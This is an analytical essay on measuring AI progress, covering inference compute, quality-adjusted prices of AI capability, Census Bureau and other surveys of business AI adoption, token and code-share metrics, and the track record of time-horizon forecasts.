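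*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends counting inference, the compute a model uses when it answers, together with training. Developers can often trade one for the other, so a combined measure would place a small model that reasons at length closer to a large model that answers at once. But training happens once and inference happens with every answer, so the total depends on how many answers the analyst includes. Suppose a model with 1 trillion parameters took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and writes 10,000 tokens per answer, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A million answers would add 0.04% to the training figure and a billion would add 40%. With a hundred billion answers, training would be only about 2% of the total.

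Operations can be added together, unlike the components of chained GDP. A tracker that recorded pretraining, post-training, synthetic data and compute per answer in separate columns could therefore calculate a total under any definition of training compute, including one that a regulator adopts later. Most of those columns would be close to zero for older models, but developers would have to supply the figures for the newest ones.

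## The price of a fixed level of capability

Users care less about the compute behind a model than about what it costs to get a piece of work done. In principle, analysts can track that cost through any change of method, because they can give the same science question to a 2023 chatbot or a 2026 agent. But it is difficult to hold the work constant while the products that do it keep changing. Economists call this quality adjustment, which means correcting a price series for changes in what one unit of the product can do.

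### Matched models and hedonic regression

A matched-model index uses only products that were available in both of the periods it compares. It averages their price changes, usually with a geometric mean. Because the index compares each product only with itself, it cannot count a change in quality as a change in price. The method works well if sellers cut the prices of old products when better ones appear. If sellers leave old prices alone and offer improvements only through new products, the index misses the improvements, because a new product has no price change to record until its second period.

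Hedonic regression instead estimates how much each characteristic of a product adds to its price. Economists first used it for cars and later for computers, where the characteristics included clock speed, memory and disk storage. The estimates let them work out what a product would have cost in a period when nobody sold it. For AI models with a single capability score, the formula is:

ln(price) = α + β × capability + δₜ + error

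Here β is the rise in log price that goes with one more unit of capability. The time dummy δₜ is a separate constant for each period t. Its change from one period to the next is the change in log price at constant capability.

Suppose two models are on sale in month 1 and two better ones join them in month 2. Prices are per million tokens.

| Model | Capability | Price in month 1 | Price in month 2 |
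|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $1 | $1 |
| B | 2 | $2 | $2 |
| C | 2 | Not on sale | $1 |
| D | 3 | Not on sale | $2 |

Neither A nor B changes its price, so the matched-model index does not move. The average price doesn't move either, since the geometric mean is $1.41 in both months. But average capability rises from 1.5 to 2. Fitting the formula to all six prices gives β = 0.42, and the time dummy changes by:

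change in δ = change in average ln(price) − β × change in average capability = 0 − 0.42 × 0.5 = −0.21

The price at constant capability therefore falls by about 19%, even though C offers B's capability for half the price. The fall is this small because A and B are still listed at their old prices and count as much as C and D. If every buyer switched to C and D, and the statistician gave A and B no weight in month 2, the same formula would show a fall of 50%.

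The method depends on knowing each product's characteristics. In *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (2023), Bajari, Cen and colleagues extracted the characteristics of clothing sold by Amazon from product text and images. Their models explained 80% to 90% of the variation in prices they had not used for fitting. Images don't show an AI model's capability, so analysts have to estimate it from test scores, with all the problems of such scales.

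### Two long series: light and computation

Quality adjustment is easier when the service a product delivers has a direct measure. Candles, lamp oil, gas and electricity can all provide light, which is measured in lumen-hours. In the 1990s, the economist William Nordhaus calculated the price of a lumen-hour from the price of each fuel and the efficiency of the device that used it. A thousand lumen-hours cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about a tenth of a cent in 1992, not adjusted for inflation. A conventional price index for lighting rose three- to fivefold over the same period, because it followed the prices of what people bought and missed most of the gain each time they moved to a new technology.

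In 2007 Nordhaus published a similar series for computation, covering hand calculation, mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. People calculating by hand could not run modern benchmark programs, so he compared the earliest methods by how long they took to do basic arithmetic and later computers by standard tests. Performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual computing, depending on the standard of comparison. The rate of improvement rose sharply around the Second World War.

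Neither series required knowing how the next device would work, because the service stayed the same. The closest AI equivalent of a lumen-hour is a correct answer or a completed task. This unit is less uniform because one question can be much harder than another, so analysts have to fix the difficulty by choosing a test.

### Price per token and cost per task

Token prices are an imperfect measure of the price of capability, just as candle prices are an imperfect measure of the price of light. One reason is that a token buys more capability each year. The median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10, did better on most benchmarks than GPT-4 at $30. Comparing their prices shows a 300-fold fall but leaves out the gain in quality.

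The other problem works in the opposite direction, because the number of tokens that a task takes varies widely. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, up to 28 times as much. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its actual cost was 38% higher, so its token use, weighted by price, must have been about seven times as large. The same model answering the same question used up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens in one run as in another.

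Since June 2026 Artificial Analysis has published each model's cost per task, which is the cost of running its whole Intelligence Index divided by the number of tasks in it. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task and scored 44 on the index, GPT-5.5 cost $0.99 and scored 55, and Claude Fable 5 cost $3.25 and scored 60. These figures are comparable only within one version of the index. When the company replaces short questions with long agentic jobs, the cost per task rises even if no model has become more expensive.

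The cost of completing a task includes failed attempts. If one model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs $0.20 on average. A model that costs $0.15 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time is cheaper, at about $0.17 per success. This assumes that the user can recognize a failure and that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. METR's repeated runs suggest that the second assumption is often false.

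### Epoch AI's thirteenfold estimate

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For each chosen score, Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach it at each point in time, comparing different models, reasoning settings and token limits. The result therefore reflects both lower token prices and more economical use of tokens. The method does not depend on how a model works, and a reasoning model that uses ten times as many tokens counts only if it is still the cheapest way to reach the score.

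The price of a fixed level of capability falls at different rates across subjects and over time. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

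Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with the science test GPQA Diamond. A model in OpenAI's o3 series, released on January 31, 2025, scored 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year. At 13-fold a year, it would have fallen only 47-fold over the same period.

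Much of the difference probably comes from the starting point. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level, by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year), and two years later by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year). Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. If the decline slowed evenly from the first rate to the second, a newly reached level would become about 140 times cheaper in 18 months. The price in the example fell about five times further. The example also ends with the release of a very cheap model, and when prices fall in steps, the decline looks steepest if the measurement stops right after a step.

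Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as that of computing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. Their AI data start in 2023, with rougher evidence back to 2021. The battery series covers 1991 to 2024, and the computing series covers about 60 years from 1940. Long series average fast and slow periods together, so the ranking would be firmer if AI were compared with the fastest few years of each technology.

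### Why the indexes disagree

Other estimates differ widely. An earlier Epoch AI study, cited in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. The lowest estimate in the table below comes from matched models. *The Price of Intelligence* joins 21,024 list prices to a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores, then calculates a matched-model index and a hedonic index. It also cites an index by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. The highest estimate in the table comes from a company blog post, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which used Artificial Analysis' cost per task. In the table, a factor of 2 means that the price halves in a year.

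| Source | What it holds constant | Period | Annual fall, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Intelligence*, matched models | The model itself | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |
| *The Price of Intelligence*, hedonic index | Capability, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.4 with other methods) |
| *The Price of Intelligence*, cheapest capable model | A minimum capability, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.6 or 2.3, depending on the minimum |
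| OECD | Model characteristics | March 2023 to January 2025 | 2.4 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score | Up to 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark score, per question | 2023 to 2026 | 13 |
| CatalystNeuro | Index score, per task | Year to August 2026 | About 30 |

The first two rows differ for the same reason as in the example with models A to D. Developers rarely change the price of an existing model, and they introduce better models at similar prices. The average list price in the study rose by 0.07 a year in logs, while the rise in capability was equivalent to a price fall of 0.58. Adjusted for capability, prices therefore fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40% a year. Half of the cumulative fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. The hedonic index did not fall from January to July 2026.

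The hedonic index also falls more slowly when every listing counts equally. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, weighting by tokens used increased the annual fall from a factor of 7 to a factor of about 21. These models come from a single marketplace, so they are weak evidence for the size of the effect in the whole market, but the effect is in the same direction as in the example, where buyers switched to C and D.

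Tracking the cheapest model should come closer to Epoch AI's method, yet the third row shows a much slower fall than the sixth. One likely reason is that the capability levels were not new. At the lower minimum, 14 models already qualified in January 2025, so the steep early decline may have been over. Another possible reason is that a price per token misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens. *The Price of Intelligence* tried to test this with a cost-per-task index, but it had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. None of the resulting estimates was precise enough to show whether the cost per task rose or fell. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices, so they neither support nor contradict the 13-fold estimate.

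The estimated price decline depends on the choice of test, even when the method stays the same. *The Price of Progress* cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024, a harder one. All these estimates use list prices, which leave out discounts and may be far below developers' costs if investors are subsidizing users.

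A change of data source can also look like a fall in price. The first version of *The Price of Intelligence* reported an annual fall of 0.73 in logs for a period that ended in August 2026. It took August prices from live web pages and all earlier prices from archived ones. A different set of listings replaced nearly all the July ones, so the index fell, although the median price change was zero for the 203 models with prices in both months. The later version ends in July and withdraws the earlier figure.

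### Saturation, leaks and tasks without an earlier price

Saturation does less harm to a price series than to a score series. Foà, Premoli and Bertolotti examined 209 models on GPQA and found the best ones approaching its ceiling. Those models' scores can hardly rise further, but the cost of reaching 75% can keep falling. However, 75% on GPQA matters less and less to buyers, and the test cannot define a level above its own ceiling. An analyst who wants to track the price of leading capability must therefore keep moving to new tests. Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months, which leaves little time to observe a price decline on each. The analyst could chain-link the declines from successive tests, but the result would no longer be the price of any one level.

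Leaked answers are especially damaging to a price series that tracks the cheapest model to reach a given score. Suppose a small model would score 72% without the leak but scores 76% because some of the questions were in its training data. Its price then becomes the recorded price of a 75% score, even though every model that reaches 75% without leaked answers costs more. A single contaminated model has less effect on a hedonic index, which averages over hundreds of models.

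Leaks affect a hedonic index through the capability scale instead. *The Price of Intelligence* links older and newer models through ten benchmarks. One of its checks could test nine of them, and six behaved differently for models released in different years. This pattern is consistent with contamination, though models from different years also differ in other ways. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998). But under the method that takes each capability estimate at face value, the annual fall in price dropped from 59% to 32%, as the removal changed the distances between models and halved the estimated price of a unit of capability. Two capability scales can therefore rank models almost identically but give very different rates of price decline.

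A fixed-level price series begins when a model first succeeds at the task, so it omits the change from impossible to expensive, which may matter more to users than later price declines. The hedonic formula can estimate what a 2026 level of capability would have cost in 2023, but only by extrapolating beyond the models then on sale, where no data can check the estimate. Nordhaus did not face this problem with computation because clerks had done arithmetic long before machines, and their wages supplied the first price. Professional fees could supply a starting price for much of the work that AI now does, but not for problems that people had also failed to solve.

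The average rate of price decline can also speed up when models reach many new levels, even if the price of each level is falling at the usual pace for its age. If half the levels in an average are new and half are two years old, Epoch AI's two rates combine to a fall of about 19-fold a year. If only a quarter are new, the fall is about 9-fold a year.

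## Surveys and usage figures for AI adoption

Estimates of business AI use in the United States at the end of 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%, even though each respondent is simply classed as using AI or not. The main official series also has a break in the middle.

### How the Census Bureau reworded its question

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. It draws a new sample of about 1.2 million employers each year and divides it into six panels, so each business receives the questionnaire every 12 weeks. Answering is voluntary, and about 20,000 businesses responded in a typical round in late 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve.

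From September 2023, the Census Bureau's survey asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The Bureau chose this narrow wording to capture substantial uses of AI and leave out incidental ones. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) noted that the share of businesses answering yes rose from 3.7% in fall 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025.

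Census Bureau staff found two problems when they interviewed respondents about the bureau's question on AI use, according to a bureau document quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Some respondents thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others answered no, then mentioned during the interview that they used AI for hiring, accounting, project management or research, or through features built into their software.

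On November 17, 2025, the Census Bureau changed its survey question to ask whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions". The measured rate immediately rose from about 10% to 17%, according to *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and elsewhere. Very little of this rise can be real growth, because use measured under the old wording had grown by 3.9 percentage points in a year, or less than half a point every six weeks.

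The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) lists no data for the six weeks from October 6 to November 16, 2025, because a federal government shutdown stopped the survey. The survey used the old wording before this gap and the new wording after it, so no round contains both.

The Census Bureau started a new series with the new wording. A Census economist who worked on the survey told Ramp that they had opposed the change because it meant losing the ability to track growth since 2023. Ramp supported the change but wrote that rewording a question makes earlier data essentially worthless. That goes too far, because the old series still shows how use in production grew from 2023 to 2025, though its levels can't be compared with the 2026 figures.

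### Two conversions of the same 5%

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that about 5% of businesses said they used AI between December 2023 and February 2024. An analyst can splice the two series in at least two ways to estimate what the new question would have found at that time.

- With a ratio, the link factor is 17 / 10 = 1.7, and the old reading becomes 5% × 1.7 = 8.5%.
- With a difference, the new question adds 17 − 10 = 7 percentage points, and the old reading becomes 5% + 7 = 12%.

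Both methods reproduce the jump from 10% to 17% exactly, but they give different estimates of earlier AI use. If 8.5% of businesses used AI in early 2024, use had doubled by the time of the change, but if 12% did, it had risen by only about 40%.

The ratio and difference methods make different assumptions about the businesses that the old question missed because they used AI only in functions such as marketing or accounting. The ratio method assumes that the number of these businesses grew in proportion to the number using AI in production. The difference method assumes that they already made up 7% of all businesses in early 2024 and that this share did not grow. Taken literally, that would put AI use at 7% even in a year when no business used AI in production. Both methods can produce figures above 100%. A conversion that multiplies the odds of a yes answer, as item response theory does,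 cannot exceed 100%, and it gives 8.8% for early 2024.

Differences between industries allow a rough test of the national conversions. Allen compared the old and new series for five large industries and found the smallest proportional jump in professional services (47%, or 10.6 points) and the largest in manufacturing (159%, or 7.5 points). The table shows the levels implied by these figures, and its last two columns show what the national conversions would have predicted.

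| Industry | Old wording | New wording | Old × 1.7 | Old + 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 12.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Professional services | 22.6% | 33.2% | 38.4% | 29.6% |

Adding 7 points comes closer in both industries, and the old question gave almost the same figure for manufacturing in 2025 as for the whole country in early 2024, but this only weakly supports the 12% estimate. The old question probably missed an unusually large share of manufacturers that used AI, because a manufacturer may find AI hard to use on a production line but easy to use in the office. The national figure was low in early 2024 for a different reason, as few businesses of any kind had started using AI.

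The St. Louis Fed tried to estimate the effect of the wording from European data. A survey in 32 European countries gives businesses a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. Only about 21% of the EU businesses that use AI use it for production, and on average, use for any purpose is five times as common as use for production. At that ratio, the American figure of about 7% in early 2025 would correspond to 34% for any purpose, and the 10% figure from October to about 45%. The new American question produced a figure of 17%.

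The European relationship therefore predicted a figure more than twice the actual American result. The St. Louis Fed thinks that more businesses recognize they use AI when asked about a list of specific technologies than when asked one general question. Leaving out businesses with fewer than 10 employees, as the European survey does, makes little difference. This suggests that a conversion factor from one survey can be badly wrong for another on the same topic, even when the two measures are closely correlated across countries.

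### What asking both questions would have settled

The Census Bureau could have sent the old wording to a random half of each panel and the new wording to the other half. With about 10,000 answers to each version, the standard errors would have been roughly 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points, so a single round would have measured the 7-point gap to within about 1 point. Both halves would have answered in the same two weeks, so real growth in AI use could not have affected the comparison.

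A longer test would also have shown which conversion works as adoption grows. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that use under the new wording had reached 24.6% in the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026. The old wording would have given 14.5% if the ratio of 1.7 still held, or 17.6% if the difference of 7 points still held. These figures are about 3 points apart, many times the sampling error, so a year of parallel questions would have ruled out at least one conversion. The test could not have measured 2024 directly, but a conversion that stayed accurate while use grew from 17% to 25% would be a much better basis for extending the series backwards.

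One of two partial substitutes is to match the same businesses' answers to the old and new questions. The Census Bureau used the same annual sample before and after the change, so a business that received the old question in late August 2025 was due to receive the new one 12 weeks later, in late November. The bureau could count how many businesses switched from no to yes, although the result would also include roughly one percentage point of real growth.

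The other substitute is a set of extra questions that the Census Bureau asked from November 2025 to February 2026. The questionnaire, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), asks whether the business used AI in each of 15 functions, including producing goods and providing services. Together, the items on those two functions come close to the old question, but they cover AI use over six months instead of two weeks.

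In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart of the Census data in which AI use among large companies seemed to fall from about 14% in July to 12% in August. Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the new survey wording, about 30% of businesses with at least 250 employees reported using AI by February 2026 and 40.7% by October. The steady rise makes a lasting decline unlikely, but nobody can tell whether the dip in the summer of 2025 was real, because the old series ended soon afterwards.

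The Census Bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026, after an executive order from President Trump renamed the technology. The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that the term replaces artificial intelligence. It also gives new examples, such as data analysis, marketing, coding and price-setting, in place of technical terms like machine learning.

By early December, 13.9% of businesses said they did not know whether they used AI, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). The figure had been 10–11% in late 2025. No one has established that the new name caused the rise. But the bureau calculates the adoption rate as a share of all answers, including "do not know", so a business that switches from "yes" to "do not know" lowers measured adoption even if its use of AI has not changed. The new examples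 could have the opposite effect by reminding respondents of uses they would otherwise have forgotten.

### Why estimates for the same months range from 18% to 78%

Several other sources measured AI use in late 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey, workers report their own use of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, executives answer for their companies. Ramp, which provides companies with payment cards and expense software, counts businesses that pay for AI products.

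| Source | Who or what supplies the data | What the percentage counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Businesses | Businesses that use AI | 18% |
| BTOS, weighted by employment | Businesses | Workers whose employer uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Ramp | Spending records | Businesses that pay for AI | 46.6% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose employer uses language models | 54% |
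| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose employer uses any AI | 78% |

One reason for the range is that some estimates count businesses and others count workers. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms employ only about 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Willison's chart shows October 2026 adoption rates of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249, 27.9% for those with 50 to 99, and about 23% for smaller ones. The average is 23% if every firm counts equally and 34% if firms are weighted by their number of employees.

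Allen considers this difference in weighting the most important source of variation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that weighting by employment raises the BTOS estimate from 18% to 32% in Census Bureau data. But weighting cannot explain the gap between 32% and 78%, since both figures are weighted by employment and both concern employers that use AI. The other differences between the surveys must therefore matter a great deal.

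Estimates of AI adoption depend partly on who answers the survey. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) puts the US share at 18%. Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives know best what their company does, whereas the person who fills in the Census form may not know. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the BTOS share would rise only to about 29% even if every respondent who answered "do not know" worked at a company that used AI.

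The surveys also differ in what respondents count as use. People answering the Census survey may think of substantial or official use, while an executive may count a few employees with a chatbot subscription. Executives may also feel pressure to report that their company uses AI. Allen notes that they may once have felt the opposite pressure, when companies worried about the security of the new tools. If so, answers to the same question would have been too low in 2023 and too high in 2025, and measured growth would exceed real growth.

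The surveys can also be checked against one another. If 41% of workers use AI at work, then at least 41% must work for an employer where someone uses AI. In response to the Census Bureau's extra questions, 23% of firms reported that their employees used AI for work tasks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that this share is 41% when firms are weighted by employment. Both 41% figures could be right only if practically every worker at those firms used AI, which is unlikely. Either many firms do not know about their employees' use or workers overstate it. The populations also differ, since the Census survey excludes government agencies and people who work for themselves without employees.

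Card spending avoids problems of memory and wording, but it measures payment instead of use. Ramp acknowledges that its measure misses businesses that use Google's Gemini at no extra charge through their office software. The measure also counts businesses that pay for subscriptions nobody uses. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses. Ramp complained that the official rate had stayed implausibly low for two and a half years, although it tripled in that time, from 3% to 9%. By September 2026, more than half of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

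The surveys differ on growth as well as levels. Reported use in the BTOS grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey it grew by 31%, or 9.7 points, in the year to November. Adoption therefore grew more than twice as fast in the BTOS when measured in percent, but more than twice as fast in the workers' survey when measured in points. A forecaster extending either trend has to choose between percent and points, and the survey data don't show which is better.

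Allen recommends the BTOS for the share of businesses that have adopted AI, the workers' survey for the share of workers who use it, and the executives' survey as an upper bound on how many workers have access to it. This advice is sensible, and it means that a long series should stay with one source. Switching from the BTOS to the executives' survey because the latter is more recent, for example, would create an apparent increase much larger than any real change in a year.

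### From whether to how much

A yes-or-no measure can saturate like a benchmark, and at 78% the survey of executives has little room to rise. Such a measure also counts a company where one person drafts emails with AI the same as one that has handed its customer service over to AI.

Adoption rates don't measure how heavily people and businesses use AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 40.7% of workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only 12% used it every day. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Britain's Office for National Statistics recently added questions about how widely businesses use AI and how many of their employees use it. Of the businesses with at least 10 employees that use AI, only 10% reported using it extensively.

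Measuring intensity of use can also change how businesses rank. In the United States, large firms are the most likely to use AI at all. But in the British data, 17% of AI-using businesses with fewer than 10 employees reported extensive use, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. A very small company can count as an extensive user because of one employee, while a large company may not count as one even with thousands of users.

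### Users and tokens

AI companies publish usage figures for their own products, and these appear sooner than most surveys. User counts depend on the period they cover, such as a day or a week. In the workers' survey, 35.2% had used generative AI at work at least once in the previous week, but only 12% had used it daily. If a company's users followed a similar pattern, switching from daily to weekly counts would almost triple its reported number of users without it gaining any.

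Adding up several AI companies' user counts also gives too high a total. In December 2025, 36.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid OpenAI, 16.7% paid Anthropic and 4.3% paid Google. These shares add up to 57.8%, but only 46.6% of the businesses paid for any AI, so many must have paid more than one company. Adding up user counts likewise counts people who use several chatbots more than once, and a single company may count a person twice if they have a private and a work account.

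Token counts seem to solve the problem of intensity, because heavy users generate more tokens. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in May 2025 that the company was processing more than 480 trillion tokens a month, about 50 times as many as a year earlier. But total tokens are the product of three quantities:

tokens = users × requests per user × tokens per request

The last of these, tokens per request, has grown with reasoning models and agents. If the average request took ten times as many tokens as a year earlier, a 50-fold rise in tokens would mean only a fivefold rise in requests. Companies rarely publish the three quantities separately, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the growth comes from more use and how much from more tokens per request. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and their totals usually combine the text that models read with the text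 they write, which costs more.

Another way to measure how much AI people use, taken from economic statistics, is to divide the growth in spending by the change in the quality-adjusted price. If spending on AI triples in a year while the price of a fixed level of capability falls 13-fold (Epoch AI's estimate), the quantity of AI at constant quality rises 39-fold (3 × 13). The hedonic index in *The Price of Intelligence* falls only by a factor of 1.7, so the same growth in spending implies about a fivefold rise. Unlike a token count, this method counts longer answers as more AI only if users pay more for them, but its result is only as reliable as the price index. Allen considers the price and quantity of the tokens that users buy important for judging whether AI investment can last, and thinks the question needs more research.

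### The share of code written by AI

Software companies often report what share of their code AI writes. When this figure became common, AI mainly worked as an advanced form of autocomplete. A programmer typed, the tool suggested the next few words or lines, and the programmer accepted or ignored the suggestion. In 2024 Google defined its figure as follows:

AI share = accepted characters / (accepted characters + characters typed by hand)

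If an engineer types 600 characters and accepts 400 suggested by an AI tool, the AI-written share is 40%. The engineer still decided what to build, divided the work into steps and approved each line as it appeared, so the share mostly measures how much typing the tool saves.

Agents have turned the share of code written by AI from a measure of typing into a measure of delegation. An engineer can now describe a task and have an agent plan the change, edit many files, run the tests and submit the result, and may review the work only at the end. A company where half the code consists of accepted suggestions and one where agents write half the code unaided would both report 50%, though the second has delegated much more of the work. The series shows no visible break because the indicator is still a share of code.

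The share of Anthropic's code written by AI has nearly reached its ceiling. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The share can therefore rise by less than 10 percentage points, however much the company changes the way it develops software.

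The filing also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, a measure that has no ceiling. Together, the two figures suggest that AI's true share of the code may be well above 90%. If engineers still wrote by hand as much code as they contributed in total in 2024, that would be only about 1/45, or 2%, of the new amount, and AI would have written about 98%. If AI's share were exactly 90%, engineers would be writing 4.5 times their entire 2024 output by hand, which is hard to explain when Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review work instead of writing it line by line.

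Code per engineer is an imperfect indicator because more code is not necessarily more useful software. Agents can write long solutions to simple problems, add tests that few people would have bothered to write, and replace each other's work. A 45-fold increase in code could therefore come with a much smaller increase in what the company achieves.

Anthropic has also begun to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, as opposed to how much code it writes. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising the work. This measure better reflects who decides what to do next, which the share of code no longer shows, and it still has room to rise.

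A measure of who led a project is also harder to keep comparable than a count of lines of code. The count requires a rule for who wrote each line, but deciding who led a project requires judgment, and Anthropic uses ratings from its own models. A newer model may judge the same work differently, as happened when Artificial Analysis replaced the judges in its ratings of office work. Anthropic could measure this effect by having each new model rate the same fixed set of records of past projects, which would provide the overlap that the Census Bureau's series lacks.

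## Which indicators have forecast best

AI already writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code, so forecasters can learn little more from that share. An indicator needs four properties to be useful for forecasting:

- It has no ceiling that it could reach before the forecast date.
- Analysts can measure old cases again when the method changes.
- Its growth rate stays about the same when its maker revises it.
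- It has a known link to outcomes people care about, such as revenue, jobs or the pace of research.

An error in the growth rate harms a forecast more than an error in the level. If every METR time horizon were ten times too long, models would reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings later than forecast, which is about two years if horizons double every seven months and one year if they double every 3.6 months. The forecast error from a wrong growth rate increases every year. Kwa, West and colleagues are more confident in their slope than in any single model's horizon, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon together (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025).

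Since several curves usually fit the past about equally well, the best evidence comes from forecasts that someone published in advance.

### Time horizons

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. Extending that trend, they calculated that it would reach one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. Models need 2.6 more doublings to reach 167 hours. At the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, they would get there around September 2027, about ten months before the forecast range begins. Even if growth immediately fell back to the original rate, they would get there in May 2028, still before the range. The 2025 forecast was therefore probably too slow.

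The same paper contained a better forecast, based on a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024 alone. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. Extending that to November 2026 gives about 13 hours at the long-run rate and 31 hours at the 2024 rate. But nobody could have known in 2025 which rate would hold. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, which would have implied almost 600 hours.

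In January 2026, Cotra forecast a longest time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Weeks later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. She called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure, extended to December 31 at its own growth rate, gives about 35 hours, which is inside her January range and about a third of her revised guess.

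However, METR changed its tasks between these two readings, so the slowdown they show may not be real. A rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November implies a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice what METR reported in November. Either the old suite overstated Opus 4.6's horizon, which had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, or the new suite gives shorter horizons for the same ability.

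Other forecasters expected slower growth. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey that opened in April 2026 and collected forecasts of the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) 3.5, and the public 3. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, as in METR's original trend. A four-month doubling time would have given about 6.4 hours.

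The experts also gave a median forecast of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success. Their two medians are consistent only if the doubling time lengthens to roughly three years after 2026. Even the seven-month trend, if extended, would reach that horizon in September 2027, earlier than the median forecasts of the superforecasters (2028) and the public (2037).

By contrast, the scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, at first overestimated progress. Readers compared its forecasts with results in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The scenario forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. One reader read its chart as forecasting an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025, but the best was still 1.5 hours in April 2026.

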